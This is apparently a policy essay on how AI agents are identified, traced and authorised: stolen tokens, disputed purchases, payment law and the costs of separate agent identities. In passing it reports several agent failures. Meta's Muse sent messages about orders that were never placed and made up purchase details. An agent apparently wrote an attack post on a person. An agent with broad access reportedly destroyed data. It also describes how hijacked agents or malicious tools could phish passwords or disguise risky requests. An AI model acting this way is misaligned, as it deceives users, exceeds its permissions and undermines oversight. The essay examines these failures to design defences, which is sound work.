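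Giving the agent its own accounts was sensible security, but it also removed the link to its owner. If the agent had used the operator's ordinary GitHub account, Shambaugh would at least have had a person's account to start from. An agent with its own name can therefore be harder to trace than one that impersonates its owner, unless someone trustworthy records who owns it. Shambaugh wants rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, with platforms obliged to enforce them. This could work without making the owner's name public, since GitHub could hold it and release it to a court.

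### What the news reports leave out

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which some Meta staff reported that Muse had sent them messages about product orders they had not placed. One, who usually chatted with Muse about fishing weather, received balances for two bank accounts he did not recognise. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called these isolated incidents. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times since September.

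Neither the posts nor the downloads give an error rate. Meta's employees have an internal forum for such complaints and know what an odd message might mean, whereas an ordinary customer might delete it. But millions of people may have used Muse without trouble, and news stories rarely cover tasks that go well.

The bias is stronger for cases of mistaken identity. If an agent's messages pass for its user's and the user is happy with them, there is no incident to report. If the agent makes a small error, other people may blame the user. Reporters hear about an agent when a flood of messages, a strange request or real damage exposes it. Their stories can show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes how, but not whether undeclared agents do more harm than declared ones. To find that out, a service would have to compare its records of both, and it can't count undeclared agents it hasn't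 detected.

Collections of incidents have the same weakness. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that draws on press articles. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the incident to a "rogue" agent and does not mention the footer or the employee's reply. A researcher who relied on it could easily count the incident as one in which staff mistook a bot for a colleague.

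### Stolen logins

To Ana's shop, a thief with her session cookie looks just like her assistant. Ionut-Cristian Florescu, a programmer who publishes free software on GitHub, found out in June 2026 how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Miasma, a program that spreads from account to account, used his stolen token to add malicious code to his projects. *The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026), which he wrote while GitHub had locked him out, describes changes that appeared to come from github-actions, the name of GitHub's own automation service.

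He later found a second set of changes under his own name. They had dull descriptions such as "Update deps" and false dates as far back as November 2023, so they looked like his own old routine work (Florescu, 2026, *Miasma worm, Part 2*). GitHub lets anyone who submits a change this way enter any author name. Florescu now advises other programmers to look for the malicious file and ignore the name on the change.

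GitHub's logs eventually showed that someone had used a token Florescu created in January, sending requests from a Microsoft cloud address. He had wiped and rebuilt both his computers in May, but that did not cancel the token. A legitimate coding agent using his token on a rented cloud computer would have left much the same record, including a burst of changes across several projects within a minute.

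GitHub's automated defences suspended Florescu's account because of the unusual activity. He was locked out for about four days, while the malicious code stayed online.

Miasma's author would have ignored any disclosure rule. Disclosure by honest operators might still help indirectly, because if most legitimate agents used verified names, unlabelled automation would stand out. Unverified names would not help, since Miasma used the name of a trusted automated service. GitHub marked the forged changes as unverified because they had no valid signature. Florescu now requires signatures on his projects' protected branches, so GitHub will reject unsigned changes to them. He also uses only short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

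Ana's shop has less evidence about who placed an order. Florescu's thief connected from an unfamiliar address, but malicious software on Ana's own computer could order through the same browser, with the same cookie, as her assistant.

### Blaming the agent

The same uncertainty lets users blame an agent for their own actions. Suppose Ana orders ten cartridges by hand, regrets it and tells the shop that her AI assistant misunderstood her. The shop can't use its log to disprove her claim, and she couldn't use the log to prove it if it were true.

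None of the incidents above involves a customer who did this, but MJ Rathbun's operator offered a similar defence, and Shambaugh tried to test it. He considered the 59 hours of unbroken activity, the speed at which long posts appeared, and the spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes that set the operator's writing apart from the agent's. He put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the attack without instructions or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was only pretending to be an AI. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the attack. He also cites an early study from Tsinghua University which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, so the last possibility is less odd than it sounds.

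Shambaugh had days of public records to study, but a shop usually has only one order, and few shops would investigate an order for a box of cartridges. A signed payment mandate would give them better evidence.

An honest customer may not know what happened either. According to Reuters, Muse made up some of the purchase information it gave Meta's staff. If Ana's assistant told her about an order that never existed, she might demand a refund for it. After a few such messages, she might assume a real order was made up too and ignore it.

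### Who pays for a disputed purchase

If Ana lives in the United States and pays by credit card, the Truth in Lending Act limits her loss from unauthorised use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if whoever uses the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. An order by her assistant does not fit this definition well, because she gave the assistant access to her account and the cartridges are delivered to her.

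Federal regulators' official commentary also covers a cardholder who lends her card to a relative or coworker. If that person spends more than she allowed, she is liable until she tells the card company that the person may no longer use the card. The rules for debit cards and bank transfers, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, are similar. It is unsettled whether an agent, or the company that runs it, counts as such a person under these rules. If the agent is only Ana's tool, as the appeals court decided under the hacking law, the purchase is her own and she is no better off.

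An American customer who disputes a charge probably gains little by telling her card company that her AI assistant made the purchase, and may gain more by claiming that a thief did. A dishonest customer therefore has a reason to hide that she uses an assistant, and the shop has a reason to want proof that she does.

A payment made by a hijacked assistant falls somewhere between these cases. The attacker who caused it had no authority from Ana, as in a theft, but he acted through software she had given access to her account. Congress wrote the substance of both Acts decades before such attacks were possible, and how they apply is unclear.

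When a card company refunds a fraudulent online payment, the card networks' rules generally pass the loss to the shop, unless the buyer went through the card company's identity check at checkout. A Visa rule from 2023 lets a shop contest the claim by citing earlier, undisputed orders with matching details, such as the device and network address. An order from an assistant in Ana's browser would match her earlier orders on both. The shop would then have a good chance of keeping the money, even if malicious software on her computer was responsible.

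European rules put more of the burden on the bank. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment counts as authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, a record that someone used her card or login does not necessarily prove that she did. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment, and she bears at most €50 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

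European banks must also normally ask the customer to confirm an online payment with a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or a code, and show her the amount and the payee. They may skip this for some payments, including those of up to €30. Ana would therefore usually have to approve a €40 payment for one cartridge, and if the assistant ordered ten, the bank would ask her to approve €400. If she did, she would have trouble blaming the assistant later.

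This safeguard works only if the assistant cannot approve the payment itself. Reuters reports that a Meta employee discovered Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. An agent with that permission might be able to read a code the bank sends by text message.

Ana may not need the payment rules for an honest mistake. Customers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so she could send back nine cartridges. She would usually pay the return postage, and the shop would pay to handle the parcel. The operator would pay neither cost unless its own terms or a court required it to.

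## What separate agent identities cost

An agent with its own identity is easier to limit, stop and trace than one that uses a person's login, but someone has to create that identity, maintain it and eventually remove it. Using a person's login avoids this work. Many people already give agents their passwords, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The engineers expect consumers to keep doing this unless the secure way to set up an agent is also the easy one.

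The engineers don't estimate what the secure way costs, and neither does *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper that the post builds on. But it is possible to count the accounts, keys and approvals that each arrangement needs.

### A firm with 500 staff

The figures below are calculated for an invented firm with 500 staff, each using 3 agents on 10 services, such as email and the accounting system. The firm can let the agents borrow their users' logins, give each agent its own account, or use delegated tokens, which name both the user and the agent. With tokens, an administrator registers each of the 3 agent products once with each service.

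| | Borrowed logins | Separate account per agent | Delegated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New identities | 0 | 500 × 3 = 1,500 | 3, one per product |
| Setting up access | Nothing | Up to 1,500 × 10 = 15,000 account grants | 3 × 10 = 30 registrations |
| Approvals by users | 0 | 0 | Up to 15,000, or 30 bulk approvals by an administrator |
| Each new employee adds | Nothing | 3 identities and up to 30 grants | No registrations |
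| Each new agent product adds | Nothing | 500 identities and up to 5,000 grants | 10 registrations |
| Each new service adds | Nothing | Up to 1,500 grants | 3 registrations |

If the firm doubled its staff, it would need up to 30,000 account grants but still only 30 registrations. Registrations depend on the number of agent products and services, while separate accounts also depend on the number of people.

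Separate accounts would take less clerical work than the count suggests. Many companies use a standard called SCIM to create and remove staff accounts automatically when someone joins or leaves. South describes a draft extension that would do the same for agents. A single rule, such as "sales assistants may read customer records", could then produce hundreds of grants. Administrators would still have to choose the rules and deal with services that don't support the standard.

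Delegated tokens suit an agent that works for one person. An agent that checks a whole department's invoices every night has no single user to name, so it needs its own account. An agent in a team's chat channel is a harder case, because its users have different permissions. South found no widely used protocol for agents that several people share.

### Agents that exist for minutes

The arithmetic depends on the firm being able to count its agents. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent configured from it, and each running copy, and note that thousands of copies of one agent may run at once. If each of the firm's 1,500 agents started 20 helpers a day, the firm would have 30,000 new identities daily, too many for anyone to approve by hand.

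SPIFFE, an existing framework for identifying short-lived programs, lets the firm's systems check a program when it starts and issue it a credential that soon expires, so no administrator has to enrol each copy. But this relies on the firm controlling the computers where the agents run. Ana's office supply shop can't inspect those computers, so it has little reason to trust a credential based only on the firm's own checks.

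Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identifying details should be permanent or last only for one task. The firm could do both by giving each agent a permanent name and each run a temporary credential. The firm's log would also have to record which agent started each helper. Otherwise, an investigator would find only the name of a program that no longer exists.

### Keys and retirement

If each of the 1,500 agents had its own key and keys were replaced every three months, the firm would make 6,000 replacements a year. With one key for each of the 30 registrations, it would make 120. Software can do most of this, but an agent stops working if its key expires, so a firm in a hurry may prefer a key that never expires.

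The NIST engineers warn against such keys because anyone who obtains one can use it, and people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. An agent can instead use a token that works only with a secret key the agent never sends, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens.

To retire an agent, the firm has to delete its identity, tell every connected service, and reassign or delete any files the agent owns. South warns that if the firm only revokes the agent's access, the agent may still be registered with services that trust it, which an attacker could exploit. If 100 of the 500 staff left in a year, the firm would have to retire 300 agent identities and remove up to 3,000 grants.

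Someone also has to know that the agent exists. Enterprise Security Tech quotes the view that every agent should have a human owner who approves its access and its risks. When that owner leaves, the firm has to find another or shut the agent down. Companies already have many forgotten accounts and keys to track. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million identities belonging to programs and machines, which found 144 for every human identity.

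Delegated tokens simplify staff departures. When a firm closes an employee's account, her agents can't get new tokens in her name, though any they already hold may keep working until they expire.

### Software licensed per account

Many business services charge for each user account. Suppose one of the firm's services costs €20 per account per month. The firm would pay €10,000 a month for its staff accounts. Separate accounts for all their agents would add €30,000 a month if the service charged the same price for agents.

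The price depends on how a service classifies the agent. On GitHub, for example, an ordinary account that a firm creates for a program uses a paid seat, but an app that the firm installs does not. A delegated token normally creates no new account, so it may cost nothing extra.

If a service charges the full price of a seat for each agent, its customers have a reason to let agents borrow employees' logins, and the service then can't tell which activity comes from agents. It could offer agent identities free, but if one employee with three agents does the work of four people, it may sell fewer seats, so it has a commercial reason to charge for agents in some way. It could charge for the work agents do, which wouldn't make a separate identity more expensive than a borrowed login.

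### Individuals, developers and services

Ana has no administrator. If she shops at 20 websites and her assistant needs its own account at each, she has to set up 20 accounts. The new accounts wouldn't have her order history, so the assistant couldn't find the cartridge she bought last time. With delegated tokens, she approves the assistant once at each shop, and it can see her old orders. If she changes assistants, she has to withdraw 20 approvals and grant 20 new ones.

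Official guidance for people like Ana is less advanced than guidance for companies. Booth and colleagues limit their first project to agents inside organisations and leave public-facing and individual agents for possible later work. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their paper received over 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a demonstration project. The NIST engineers report that the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that took over Google's payment protocol, is in the early stages of studying ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user.

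For developers, the main difficulty is the number of services. An operator whose assistant works at 1,000 shops may need 1,000 registrations, unless the shops accept a description that the operator publishes once on its own website. The operator also has to store tokens for every user, renew them during long tasks and delete them when a user leaves. South warns that if each vendor invents its own identity system, developers will have to build a separate connection for each. Otsuka and colleagues find that current products already use incompatible credentials.

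A large operator can spread this expense over millions of users, but a student who wrote a free assistant can't. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review of comments sent to NIST, likewise says that security standards in general cost smaller firms proportionally more.

A service that accepts delegated tokens has to run a login server or pay another company to run one. Most of the work is the same whether a shop has 100 customers or 100,000, so small shops are the least likely to do it. Checking signatures costs a shop less if the company that protects its website already does it.

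Older software may not support agent tokens. South suggests putting a gateway in front of it, a program that checks the agent's token and exchanges it for the kind of key the old system accepts. This avoids rewriting the old system, but its log may then show only the gateway's key, so an investigator would need the gateway's log as well.

### What borrowed logins cost

The table counts only setup work, so borrowed logins seem free. Their other costs come later, and not every firm will incur them.

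An agent with a person's login can usually do everything that person can. If an employee who has permission to delete customer records asks her agent to format a spreadsheet, the agent can usually delete those records too. The NIST engineers warn that an agent with broad access may try unexpected routes to its goal and destroy whole datasets. This reportedly happened in the Kiro outage at AWS.

The firm also can't tell which of an employee's three agents, if any, used her password. This matters most in finance and health care, where firms may have to prove who approved something.

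Stopping an agent is also harder. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in one of the firm's three agent products:

- With delegated tokens, the firm cancels that product's 10 registrations. Staff keep working, and so do their other agents.
- With separate accounts, it disables 500 agent identities, perhaps with one command if it keeps them all in one directory.
- With borrowed logins, it may have to end up to 5,000 sessions, for 500 people on 10 services. The staff have to log in again, and if the faulty agent is still running in their browsers, it regains access when they do.

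In the last case, the firm can instead remove the faulty software from every computer, if it knows where the software is. The service can't remove it, so if it sees only the employee's name, it has to suspend the employee to stop the agent, much as GitHub suspended Florescu over a thief's activity.

### Approving without reading

An agent with narrow permissions may also ask for approval more often than one with its user's full access, because it has to ask whenever a task needs access it lacks. Critics object that people who see too many requests stop reading them and click "allow", which makes the limits worthless.

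South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will attract the most clicks. The agent might pause campaigns, change bids and transfer money hundreds of times in a few seconds, too fast for the analyst to consider each step.

The NIST engineers compare frequent approval requests from agents to an attack on login systems. An attacker who has stolen a password sends repeated approval requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. A hacker got into Uber this way in 2022, through a contractor's account. An agent that asks too often can get people into the same habit of accepting requests, even with no attacker involved.

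Research on phones supports the objection. Felt, Ha and colleagues reported in 2012 that only 17 percent of the Android users they studied paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. Those users saw the list only once for each app, so people are unlikely to read more carefully when an agent asks 40 times a day.

But the objection is to frequent approval requests, and an agent can identify itself without them. Ana can approve her assistant once, and the shop can then record which orders the assistant placed. A firm that finds the requests useless could widen an agent's permissions but keep the agent's separate name, so that it can still trace the agent and switch it off.

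Systems can also ask users for approval less often without removing the limits. South suggests that users or administrators set rules in advance, for example that an agent may move up to €500 a day between campaigns. The analyst's agent could then make hundreds of small changes without a prompt, and the system would block any that broke the rule. A user could also approve a whole task, such as booking travel for a conference, and let software work out the permissions the task needs. The NIST engineers mention a similar idea, a "flight plan", in which the user approves the agent's planned actions all at once.

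South's third suggestion is to ask the user only about unusual or risky actions. The request goes to her phone, and the agent can continue with other work until she answers. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this method can keep up with the number of actions agents take. That objection is strong if people have to approve every action, but weaker if they see only a few exceptions. Software then has to choose the right exceptions, and a hijacked agent might avoid a prompt by making its requests look routine.

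Engineers can also confine an agent to a closed-off part of the computer, where mistakes do little harm. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this cut its coding agent's permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. The figure doesn't show whether staff read the remaining prompts more carefully.

All these methods need someone to set sensible limits. If Ana gets tired of prompts and lets her assistant spend €1,000 without asking, her limit will not stop it from buying ten cartridges.

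Attackers can also use prompts to steal passwords. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task, and a malicious tool could ask for her password. Under the protocol, developers are not supposed to request sensitive information this way. South describes a safer method, in which the user is sent to a trusted web page to enter the password and the agent never receives it.
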